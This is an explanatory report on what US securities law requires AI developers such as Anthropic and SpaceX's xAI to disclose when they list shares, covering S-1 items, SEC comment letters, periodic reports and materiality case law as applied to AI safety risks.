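# What Stock-Market Listing Makes AI Developers Disclose, and What Their Filings Reveal About Safety

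## What does going public mean, and which AI developers have done it?

A company goes public when it first offers its shares to the general public and a stock exchange lists them for trading. This first sale is called an initial public offering, or IPO. In the United States, the company must first file a long description of its business, finances and risks with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, and must keep reporting afterwards. Two frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, came under these rules in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the AI developer xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed in November.

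Both listings came in a year of open worry about AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the development of increasingly powerful models, and Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later backed that position, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Stock-market filings therefore interest even people who don't plan to buy shares. In its filings, a developer must describe what could go wrong, and it is legally liable for what it writes. But lawmakers designed the filings for investors, so the problems described won't necessarily concern safety, meaning the risk that AI models cause serious harm.

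### Private and listed companies

A share is a part of the ownership of a company and usually carries a vote, though sometimes that vote counts for little. A single special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The shares of a private company belong to its founders, its staff and invited investors. Those investors can ask for figures before they invest, and usually promise to keep them secret. Everyone else depends on leaks and what the company chooses to publish. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had still not told the public how much money it was making when it took its first formal step towards a listing in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026).

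A listed company's shares trade on a public exchange, where buyers and sellers do not know each other or the company's managers. Small investors cannot get financial information by asking the company privately, so securities law requires the company to publish the same information to everyone.

Developers accept that obligation mainly because they need money. Primack (2026) wrote in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that revenue at the AI giants is not keeping pace with spending. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it when it filed. But Anthropic had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told the Associated Press that one reason to list is that the public markets are "much bigger than the private markets". She also expected listing to improve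 OpenAI's standing, since outsiders would then be checking its balance sheet.

Early owners have their own reason to want a listing, since they can seldom turn their shares into cash before it. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. But going public also means losing privacy and some freedom. OpenAI said in June that a listing might be a while off because some of what it wanted to do was probably easier as a private company.

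### The prospectus, the audit and their readers

The prospectus describes a company and its risks to potential investors. In a US listing, it is the main part of a registration form called the S-1. The SEC's Regulation S-K governs the text, and its Regulation S-X governs the financial statements. The company must also add any other information needed to keep its disclosures from being misleading, according to SEC guidance on the form. Anthropic's S-1 ran to 335 pages. Its risk factors, the list of things that could make the investment go badly, start on page 26.

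SEC staff review this document to check whether the company has told investors what the rules require. They do not vouch for its accuracy, or judge whether the company is a good investment or its products are safe. Anthropic had to state on the cover that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

In an audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's financial statements. The auditors test the company's records, compare the statements with accounting rules and give an opinion on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly. The opinion covers only the accounts, and the auditors do not test AI models. They audit full-year statements, while figures for part of a year, such as those for the first half of 2026 in Anthropic's S-1, are normally unaudited.

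Even accounts that follow every rule need careful reading. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, and *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* (Ortutay and Condon, 2026) mentions the figure alongside the huge cost of building AI. Mowshowitz traced most of the loss to notes, a form of debt, whose value was tied to that of Anthropic's shares. As the shares rose, the company had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss, although it paid out no cash. Its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz's reading explains the size of the loss much better than operating costs do, and it was possible only because the S-1 broke down the total.

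Professionals do most of this reading, including fund managers deciding whether to buy and analysts who publish recommendations. Needham, an investment bank, started its coverage of Anthropic with a "buy" rating and a target of $150 a share. Journalists and commentators read too, and Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, published a long commentary two days after the filing. Small investors had a larger part in this offering than they often do, since Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for them (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Many other people will come to own a little of the company without choosing it or opening the prospectus, because their retirement plans hold index funds, which buy the shares of every company on a given list (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).

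### From confidential draft to first trade

Anthropic took five and a half months to go from its first filing to its first day of trading. Preparation starts before the first filing. A company needs lawyers, accountants and underwriters, which are the investment banks that sell the shares to investors. In its guide for newcomers, the SEC staff also tells companies to study an exchange's listing standards.

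On June 1, 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. Its public notice was a few sentences long and gave no price or number of shares. Anthropic wrote that the draft "gives us the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". During the review, SEC staff send comments and questions, and the company revises the draft.

According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, a company must publish its S-1 and every confidential draft at least 15 days before its road show, the round of meetings at which managers present the company to large investors. Anyone can then compare the versions to see which warnings the company added, softened or dropped.

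Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, so its road show could start no earlier than November 10. The filing still left the price and number of shares blank. Anthropic (2026) noted in its announcement that it could not yet sell shares or accept offers for them. A company can do so only after the SEC declares its registration "effective", and that declaration also starts its duty to file regular reports, as the SEC's *Going Public* explains.

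The SEC did so on November 18, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share the same day. By then the SEC had had a version of the document for 170 days, and the public had had one for 23 days. According to the pricing notice (Anthropic, 2026), the sale consisted of 980 million shares, of which Anthropic sold about 956 million and existing holders sold the rest. The total came to $81.3 billion, with about $79.4 billion going to Anthropic before the banks' fees and almost $2 billion going to the other sellers.

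Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19 under the symbol ANT. The first trades were at $111.50, and for a while the price valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price of $83, as reported by Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Anthropic received none of that gain because it had already sold the shares at the offer price. From the first day of trading, the share price gives a running measure of what investors think of the company's news, including any news about safety.

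Anthropic had also given its underwriters a 30-day option to buy another 147 million shares. The banks used the whole option, according to a headline shown beside EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), which raises the total to about $93.5 billion. The same kind of option explains why press reports give two figures for SpaceX's sale in June, $75 billion without it and nearly $86 billion with it. Anthropic's offering is the largest in history whether or not the option shares are counted.

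### Where the main developers stand

| Developer | Whose shares trade | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 |
| xAI (Grok) | SpaceX, its owner | S-1 public on May 20, 2026; trading since June 2026 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | Zhipu | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
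| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | Alphabet, its owner | Listed since 2004, as Google |
| Meta | Meta | Listed since 2012 |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | None | Private; announced a confidential draft S-1 on June 8, 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Safe Superintelligence | None | Private |

AI developers' filings differ in how much of the business they cover and which rules they follow. Anthropic's cover only an AI developer. Alphabet's cover a search and advertising group that includes Google DeepMind, and SpaceX's cover rockets and satellites as well as xAI, so a fact that would take up pages in Anthropic's prospectus may get a line in theirs, or none. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, report under Hong Kong's listing rules and not to the SEC.

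OpenAI's expected listing date has moved several times. In September 2026 the company ruled out a listing that year, a decision The National linked to safety and to concern over the pace of AI development. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that on November 4 the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it would be ready in 2027, though it also wanted stronger finances in case that plan slipped. By December 1 the listing was expected in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes added that OpenAI was now seeking at most $20 billion from private investors, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors had shown less interest than it hoped. Safety and money may both have contributed to the delay, but outsiders have little means of telling which mattered more while OpenAI stays private.

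### Investors and everyone else

The US Congress created the registration system in 1933, after the stock-market crash of 1929, so that people could judge what they might lose before they bought shares. Whether a fact belongs in a filing still depends largely on whether it would matter to an investor. An accident with an AI model, however, can injure people who own no shares. Investors often need to know about such harm because it can lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation for the company. But the harm may not matter to them as investors if the company would never pay for the damage, or if the damage would be so great that the share price no longer mattered to anyone. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its models could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in a list of risks that also includes the loss of key staff and a shortage of computing power. The interests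 of investors and outsiders sometimes conflict. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* listed that duty among the things that might lead investors to pay less for the shares.

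## What must an AI developer disclose once it sells shares to the public?

US securities law has no rule written for AI developers. Anthropic and SpaceX must cover the same subjects as a bank or a supermarket chain: what the business does, where its money comes from, who controls it and what could go wrong. They disclose facts about the safety of their AI models when those facts bear on one of these subjects. Their duties start with the S-1 and the SEC staff's questions about it, and continue after the listing with annual, quarterly and event reports for as long as the company stays public.

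### What the S-1 must contain

Item 101 of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe its products, its sources of revenue, its dependence on particular customers and the effects of complying with government regulation, so far as these are material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in making a decision. The company must also describe its workforce, including any staffing measures that managers use to run the business. An AI developer might therefore have to explain what new AI laws will cost it. It would have to disclose the size of its safety team only if managers used that number to run the business and the number was material.

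Item 103 requires a company to describe material lawsuits against it, and cases that it knows a government authority is considering. The company must name the court and the parties and summarize the alleged facts, so a prospectus could include an account of how a chatbot allegedly harmed someone. But a company may leave out a claim for damages of no more than 10% of its current assets, which are cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year. Anthropic held about $131 billion when it filed. If most of that counted as current assets, the threshold was around $13 billion, and a lawsuit over several deaths could fall far below it. Accounting rules on possible losses may still require the company to include such a claim in its accounts.

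Environmental cases brought by a government authority have a much lower threshold. The company must report one unless it expects a penalty under $300,000, or under a somewhat higher limit that it may set for itself. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) raised that figure from $100,000. Government cases about AI models have no special threshold.

Item 105, as reprinted in the National Law Review, requires a company to discuss its risk factors, which are the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. The company must write this discussion in plain English, group the risks under headings and put generic ones at the end. The SEC expected its 2020 changes to produce shorter and more specific lists, but the risk factors in SpaceX's S-1 take up about 38 pages.

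Item 105 probably brings out more about safety than any other item. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), SpaceX warned in its prospectus that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools. The prospectus presented harm to the people in those images as a risk to sales. Item 105 does not require a company to estimate how likely a risk is or to publish the tests behind a warning, so a developer can warn investors of a catastrophe without telling them how its latest model performed in its staff's tests for dangerous abilities.

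Item 303 requires managers to discuss the company's results and finances, including any trend or uncertainty they know of that is reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, income or cash. Suppose a developer repeatedly finds a fault in testing that will probably delay its next model by six months. If the delay would noticeably reduce revenue, the company should describe it here, and a general warning that models can have faults would not be enough. Item 303 also covers large spending commitments, such as Anthropic's contracts for computing power.

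Other items cover the people in charge. Item 402 requires a company to explain how it pays its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other best-paid executives, and what the pay is meant to reward. Readers can learn from this whether bonuses depend on revenue, releasing models or meeting safety goals. Items 401 and 407 cover the directors' backgrounds and which directors are independent of management. Further items require the company to describe each class of shares and its votes, so readers can see who could overrule the managers in a dispute about safety. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. At SpaceX, Musk's shares let him choose the whole board. Both are "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt them from some governance standards, including the requirement that most directors be independent.

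Item 404 covers dealings worth more than $120,000 between the company and its insiders: directors, executives, their close relatives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. A contract that gives a large shareholder influence over how a developer trains or releases its models could be disclosed under this rule. But Anthropic says on its cover page that mainly strategic business partners hold its Class N shares, which carry almost no voting rights, and owning those shares may not by itself make a partner an insider under Item 404. The company must separately attach its most important contracts to the S-1, though it can black out terms that are both immaterial and confidential.

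Staff departures can fall outside all these items. Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group criticized SpaceX for leaving the departure of xAI's co-founders out of its S-1. Item 401 covers the people who run the company now, and no item requires a list of the scientists who have left.

Under Regulation S-X, a company of Anthropic's size must provide audited balance sheets for two year-ends and audited statements of income and cash flow for three years. The company also provides unaudited figures for the current year so that the numbers are recent enough when the sale begins. The regulation does not require a separate figure for safety spending.

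### Mine safety has an item, but model safety does not

The University of Cincinnati College of Law's *Regulation S-K (17 CFR Part 229)* lists disclosure items about a company's business, including mine safety (Item 104) and, for annual reports, cybersecurity (Item 106), but none of the business items covers AI models.

Securities law can directly require companies to disclose facts about safety, as Item 104 does for mines. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered companies that operate mines in the United States to report serious safety violations, proposed fines and deaths at each mine, even if the numbers are too small to matter to investors. A mining company must also file an event report within four business days if inspectors order people out of a mine because of imminent danger.

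An equivalent item for AI might require the results of tests for dangerous abilities, or a count of serious incidents. No item of Regulation S-K currently requires a developer to attach a system card (its report on the tests and safety findings for one model) or its safety framework (its policy on which dangers it tests for and how it responds). The developer must include such facts only if they are material, or if leaving them out would make something else in the filing misleading.

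### No lighter regime for the largest companies

In 2012, Congress created lighter duties for "emerging growth companies" to encourage young businesses to list. The main condition is annual revenue below $1.235 billion. Anthropic and SpaceX both have far more revenue than that, and neither checked the "emerging growth company" box on the cover of its S-1.

A much smaller AI developer could list as an emerging growth company, which may provide two years of audited accounts instead of three and say much less about executive pay. For up to five years, it also needs no outside audit of its internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. Anthropic and SpaceX get none of this relief. Their extra year of accounts lets readers see how fast costs grew, and their fuller pay sections would show whether executives receive a safety bonus.

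### The SEC's questions and when they become public

SEC staff comment on the drafts and may ask for an explanation, more detail or evidence for a claim. The company answers in writing, and the exchange often takes several rounds.

The SEC's review of SpaceX's listing is public. SpaceX submitted its first draft (*Confidential Draft Submission No. 1*, 2026) on March 30 and received the first comments on April 24. It submitted a second draft on May 7 and published its S-1 on May 20. Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), in *Post-mortem*, counted four rounds of comments, with 56 comments in the SEC's first letter. In a recent sample of 50 listings, the average first letter had 22 comments and the longest had 45. But other complicated companies have also received long first letters. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase received 55 comments, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba received 86.

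The SEC keeps these letters confidential until at least 20 business days after it declares a registration effective. It released SpaceX's on July 13, a month after trading began. For Anthropic, whose registration took effect on November 18, the earliest date is December 17, 2026. The wait can be longer. Letters for Figma, a design-software company, took nearly two months to appear.

Until then, readers can compare a company's confidential drafts with its public S-1, but they cannot be certain which changes the SEC prompted, as the National Law Review points out. Usvyatsky and McKenna made that comparison for SpaceX in May, and the letters later confirmed several of their guesses. SEC staff had asked about risk factors, shareholders' rights, tax, how long SpaceX expects its equipment to last, its agreement with Anthropic, and whether it should break down its AI business further. They also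 asked repeatedly why the company did not report its number of monthly active users.

Usvyatsky and McKenna don't name model safety as a topic of the comments, although the comments on risk factors may have touched on it. Some comments led to no change in the prospectus, so readers could have learned of them only from the letters. Anthropic's letters will therefore be worth checking for questions about how the company supports its safety statements, even where the wording of its S-1 stayed the same.

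### The reports that follow

The annual report, Form 10-K, repeats much of the S-1 with a new year of audited accounts. It must include updated risk factors, legal proceedings and known trends, and it adds the cybersecurity item. Once a developer has filed two or three annual reports, readers can follow how its safety warnings change from year to year.

Anthropic's first annual report, on Form 10-K, is due on March 31, 2027, if its financial year ends on December 31, as the half-year figures in its S-1 suggest. SpaceX has the same deadline if it also reports by calendar year. Both companies ticked "non-accelerated filer" on their S-1s, and companies in that category have 90 days after the end of the year to file. The largest listed companies have 60 days, but a company joins that group only after it has been reporting for 12 months and has filed one annual report. Under the present rules,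 Anthropic and SpaceX would have only until February 29, 2028, to file their second annual reports.

A listed company also sends shareholders a proxy statement before each annual meeting. The statement lists what they will vote on and must describe the board's role in overseeing risk. A developer could say there which directors see safety test results before a model is released, but a general description of the board's committees would probably satisfy the rule.

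Companies file Form 10-Q, a quarterly report with unaudited accounts, after each of the first three quarters of the year. They must update their legal proceedings and report any material change in their risk factors, so investors should not have to wait for the next 10-K to learn of a new danger. The report is due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on the type of company, according to the law firm Dorsey. Anthropic's first 10-Q will probably cover January to March 2027 and appear by mid-May. Its final prospectus should already have covered the third quarter of 2026, because its figures for the first half of that year were too old for a registration that took effect on November 18.

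A listed company must report some events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days, rather than wait for its quarterly report. These include a major new contract, a change of auditor or the arrival of a director. SpaceX (2026) filed an 8-K on June 17 about a new board member, Mr. Botha. The filing also covered pay above the $120,000 threshold for disclosing dealings with insiders. A company must also report when its chief executive, finance chief or another top officer leaves, but the head of a safety team is seldom senior enough for this rule to apply.

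The rule on directors who quit could reveal more. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter from the director about it. A director who left Anthropic's board in protest at a model's release could put the reasons on the public record within days. The form has no item for an accident with a model, though a company can report one voluntarily.

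Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") limits what managers can tell investors in private. If they give material information to an analyst, a fund manager or a shareholder likely to trade on it, the company must also give it to the public. If the disclosure was deliberate, the company must do this at the same time. If it was accidental, the company has 24 hours or until the next trading day begins, whichever is later. Before the listing, Anthropic could show a favored investor the test results of an unreleased model. It can still do so if the investor agrees to keep them confidential, and it can share them with regulators or outside safety testers. The regulation does not require a company to publish information it hasn't shared with any investor. It may also make managers more guarded, since a casual remark about a worrying test could oblige the company to make that information public.

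The chief executive and the finance chief must personally sign a certification in every 10-K and 10-Q. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no false or misleading statement about anything material and the accounts are fair. They also take responsibility for disclosure controls, the procedures that carry important information from the rest of the company to the people who write its reports. These controls also cover non-financial information, so if engineers find a fault serious enough to matter to investors, the company needs a way to get that news to its lawyers and executives in time.

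A newly listed company can leave the audit of its internal controls out of its first 10-K. Anthropic's managers must assess its controls for the first time in the report for 2027, which comes out in early 2028, and its auditor must then give an opinion as well. The auditor will test how the company keeps its accounts accurate, but not how it guards its model weights or who can approve a release.

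### Plans to require less

The SEC was trying to reduce several of these duties just as the two developers became subject to them. By early December 2026 it had not adopted its main proposals, so the existing rules still applied.

On May 5, the SEC proposed letting companies replace quarterly reports with half-yearly ones on a new Form 10-S, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies in Lieu of Quarterly* says companies of any size could choose this, so Anthropic and SpaceX could too. Their executives would then certify two reports a year instead of four. New AI models appear every few months, and a change in a developer's risks could go about twice as long without a scheduled update, though event reports would continue.

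The law firm Cahill's *Making SEC Registration Great Again* (2026) describes a further set of proposals, made on May 19. They would give many smaller companies lighter duties and let almost any newly listed company sell more shares using a short registration form. Anthropic and SpaceX are far larger than the companies the lighter duties are for, but the short form could matter to them because a company using it relies on reports it has already filed instead of writing a full new prospectus.

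The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed on November 13, would concentrate executive pay disclosures on the chief executive and the finance chief. A head of research who is now among the five executives covered could be left out, and the public could then no longer see whether the company pays its research leaders for speed or for caution. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment.

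Another proposal would abolish Rule 14a-8, which shareholders use to ask companies for information. The SEC (2026) proposed this in September, as Beyoud (2026) reported in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*. The rule usually requires a company to put a qualifying shareholder's proposal to a vote at its annual meeting, and a shareholder could use it to request a report on model safety. At Anthropic, such a request could hardly pass if the founders opposed it, because they hold just over half the votes, but the company would have to print it and respond in public.

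The SEC is also reviewing Regulation S-K as a whole. Discussing the review in July, its chair, Paul Atkins, argued that years of added rules have buried investors in trivial detail (Atkins 2026, *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*). Several law firms have suggested a "materiality overlay", which would let a company skip any item whose answer is not material, and Atkins said this might help. He also holds that information is material only if it helps investors judge their financial returns, and he rejects "double materiality", the idea that companies should also report their effects on the world. A new item on model safety, written for the people an accident might hurt, would conflict with that view. Such an item is unlikely while Atkins leads the SEC, unless Congress orders it, as it did for mine safety.

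### Before and after a listing

| Subject | While the developer is private | Once it is listed in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | Chosen investors see them, usually in confidence | Three audited years of income and cash flow in the S-1, then audited accounts yearly and unaudited figures quarterly |
| Risks | No duty to publish a list | Material risks in the S-1 and each 10-K, with material changes in each 10-Q |
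| Lawsuits and government cases | Outsiders must search court records and the news | Material cases in the S-1, 10-K and 10-Q, except damages claims up to 10% of current assets |
| Known trends | The company chooses what to tell | Managers must discuss those likely to affect results or cash |
| Executive pay and insider dealings | Normally secret | Pay of the top five executives, and insider dealings above $120,000 |
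| Sudden events | The company chooses what to announce, and when | An 8-K for events on the SEC's list, usually within four business days |
| Briefings for investors | The company can tell some more than others | Material facts go to everyone, unless the investor agrees to confidentiality |
| Personal sign-off | None for the public | The chief executive and finance chief certify every 10-K and 10-Q |
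| SEC staff's questions | No routine review | Comments on the S-1 and later reports, with the letters published afterwards |
| Model tests, safety policies and accidents | No SEC item | Still no SEC item, so they appear only if material or needed to keep the filing from misleading |

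## When does a safety risk have to be disclosed, and what if it is left out?

A developer usually has to disclose a safety problem only if it is material, but Regulation S-K doesn't say how likely or how serious a problem must be to count as material. The Supreme Court has answered most of that question in cases where investors accused a company of misleading them.

### How important a fact must be

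The basic test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). TSC's shareholders had to vote on selling the company to National Industries, which already owned 34% of it. The document they received did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. A shareholder sued, and an appeals court held that any fact a shareholder "might" consider important is material.

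The Supreme Court found this standard too broad because managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it need not change the shareholder's decision.

TSC's shareholders already knew that National owned 34% of the company and had chosen half its directors, so the Court would not rule without a trial that the omitted job title was material. The same reasoning could help an AI developer that publishes a lot. If a system card on its website already reports a model's dangerous ability, repeating it in the prospectus may add little to the total mix of information, while a test result that only the staff have seen could add much more.

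Safety risks are usually uncertain, and the Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a supplier to the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. The company argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides have agreed on a price and a structure.

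The Supreme Court refused to set any such fixed point. It held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how probable the event is and how much it would matter to the company. A small company ceases to exist when another firm buys it out, so buyout talks can be material early on, even though most early talks may fail.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model will cause an accident that halves the value of a $1.5 trillion company, which is roughly what Anthropic was worth at its offer price. The accident would cost shareholders $750 billion, so the expected loss is $7.5 billion. This is only about 42 cents per $83 share, but it is five times the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over pirated books. The Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) named that settlement as something an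 AI developer's S-1 would disclose. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $75 million and the case for disclosure would be much weaker.

The Court did not set a dollar threshold. The expected loss is only a guide, because many investors would worry more about a small chance of losing half their money than about a guaranteed loss of 0.5%.

The probability of a serious AI accident is hard to estimate because nobody has a long record of such accidents to work from, and managers who honestly believe the chance is tiny may decide to leave the risk out. Courts are not supposed to judge that decision by what happened later. The Ninth Circuit's *Securities Misrepresentations or Omissions Materiality*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, tells jurors to consider the circumstances at the time of the statement or omission.

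However, a company can't wait for statistical proof of harm before disclosing a risk. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It withheld reports of harm and lawsuits about the remedy, its main product, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*. The company argued that the reports were immaterial because they were not statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test, as WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases* explains. By the same logic, a few well-documented cases of a model helping someone build a weapon could be material, even if there were too few to show how often this happens.

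### Harm that the company does not pay for

Harm to outsiders counts toward materiality only to the extent that it also hurts the company. Suppose criminals use a model in a cyberattack that costs hospitals and their patients $100 billion, and courts make the developer pay only $2 billion because the criminals bear most of the blame. If the chance of such an attack is 1%, the public's expected loss is $1 billion and the shareholders' is $20 million, or about 0.001% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. Lost customers and new regulation could raise the shareholders' loss, but nothing in the materiality test ensures that it rises in proportion to the public's.

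Shareholders also cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If an accident caused $10 trillion of damage, that company's shareholders could lose at most $1.5 trillion, and the other $8.5 trillion would not count towards materiality.

Human extinction is the extreme case. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also considered the risk from current models low. If an investor accepted a 10% chance, the expected loss on a $1.5 trillion company would be $150 billion, 20 times the loss in the accident example. It is hard to see how a risk of that size could be immaterial under the reasoning in *Basic*.

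But avoiding Anthropic's shares would not protect an investor from extinction, which would wipe out every other investment too. Knowing the risk would therefore not help anyone choose between Anthropic and a supermarket chain. State of AI concluded that an extinction warning is either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error, and that competent lawyers could argue for either. The argument for materiality seems stronger when shareholders vote, as they did in *TSC*, because they might reduce the risk by electing more careful directors, even though they can't escape it by selling. At Anthropic, the founders' special share leaves other shareholders little power to do so.

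Anthropic's S-1 warns of existential risk. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in the filing. After an existential catastrophe, lawsuits could not enforce the duty to disclose such a risk, because no investors or courts would be left. Investors could sue earlier, though, if a company's share price fell after evidence came out that it had hidden what it knew about the danger.

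### Errors and gaps in the prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if, when a registration statement such as an S-1 took effect, it contained an untrue statement about a material fact or left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from misleading. For Anthropic, Section 11 applies to the version that took effect on November 18, 2026.

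Investors do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, or even that it was careless. The company has almost no defense except to show that the buyer already knew the truth or that the shares fell for another reason, such as a general market crash. If Anthropic's staff had known of a material safety problem and never told the executives who signed the S-1, the company would still be liable for omitting it if a rule required its disclosure.

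Investors can also sue the directors, the executives who signed, the underwriters and, for the audited accounts, the auditors. These defendants have a "due diligence" defense if they can show that they investigated with reasonable care and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate. Underwriters such as Goldman Sachs, one of the banks on the cover of Anthropic's S-1, therefore have a reason to question a developer about its safety tests before a listing, though the public does not normally see the answers.

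The offer price limits the damages investors can claim. An investor who bought Anthropic's shares at the offer price of $83 and sued when they were worth $50 could claim up to $33 a share. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first day of trading could also claim no more than $33, because amounts paid above the offer price don't count. If the shares became worthless, all the investors together could recover at most about $93.5 billion, the total price of the shares sold in the offering.

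Many buyers may find it hard to use Section 11. In a 2023 case about Slack, a maker of office software, the Supreme Court held that investors must show that their shares came from the registered sale. People who bought directly in Anthropic's offering can do this easily. But staff could sell some of their existing shares from the first day of trading, so someone who bought on the exchange may be unable to prove that their shares came from the offering.

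SpaceX's prospectus illustrates how a dispute over an omitted fact might go. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026) reports SOC Investment Group's argument that leaving out the departure of xAI's co-founders kept investors from making fully informed decisions. No SEC item requires that fact, so an investor would have to show that the omission made another statement misleading. The risk factors, as quoted by Bloomberg Tax, mention continuing "changes in personnel" in SpaceX's AI business, which an investor could call a half-truth. SpaceX could answer that the departures were already public and so part of the total mix of information available to investors.

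### Misleading statements after the listing

Section 11 does not cover blog posts, interviews or most of the reports a company files after it lists. Investors who feel misled by these usually sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling shares. The rule can cover a system card or a chief executive's remark about safety if investors could be expected to rely on it. The rule also covers sales of private companies' shares.

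As Open Casebook explains, investors must prove roughly what they would in an ordinary fraud case: a false or misleading statement about a material fact, intent, reliance on the statement and a resulting loss. Most courts accept extreme recklessness in place of intent.

Few shareholders who sue over a statement have read it. Under *Basic*, they can still show reliance because courts may presume that a public share price reflects public statements about the company. Anyone who bought at that price has in effect relied on those statements, including a saver whose index fund bought the shares automatically. Investors in a private company have no such market price and must normally show that they relied on the statement themselves.

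Intent is hard to prove, especially in cases about safety. Under a 1995 law, investors must present facts that strongly suggest it before they can demand the company's internal documents. Those documents usually contain the test results and staff warnings that would show what managers knew. Investors therefore depend on leaks, former employees and whatever the developer has chosen to publish.

The Supreme Court narrowed the rule further in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored high-sulfur fuel oil. A shipping regulation was about to restrict its use, but the company did not discuss this with investors. When Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell 41%. Investors argued that Item 303 required the company to disclose the regulation as a known uncertainty, and that its silence was therefore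 fraud.

The Court unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5 covers lies and half-truths, but not "pure omissions", where a company says nothing on a subject. In the opinion, Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. The child tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert, but makes a pure omission by not mentioning it.

Suppose a developer finds a fault that will probably delay its next model, and wrongly leaves it out of its annual report. If the report also says the model is on schedule, investors can sue under Rule 10b-5. If the omission doesn't make anything in the report misleading, they have no claim under that rule, but the SEC can still act because Item 303 required the disclosure. Had the developer left the same fault out of its S-1, investors could have sued under Section 11. Investors are therefore better protected against omissions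 when the company first sells shares than in its later annual reports.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements covered | The registration statement on the day it takes effect | Any statement connected with buying or selling shares |
| Silence about a fact | Covered if a rule required the fact | Covered only if it makes a statement misleading |
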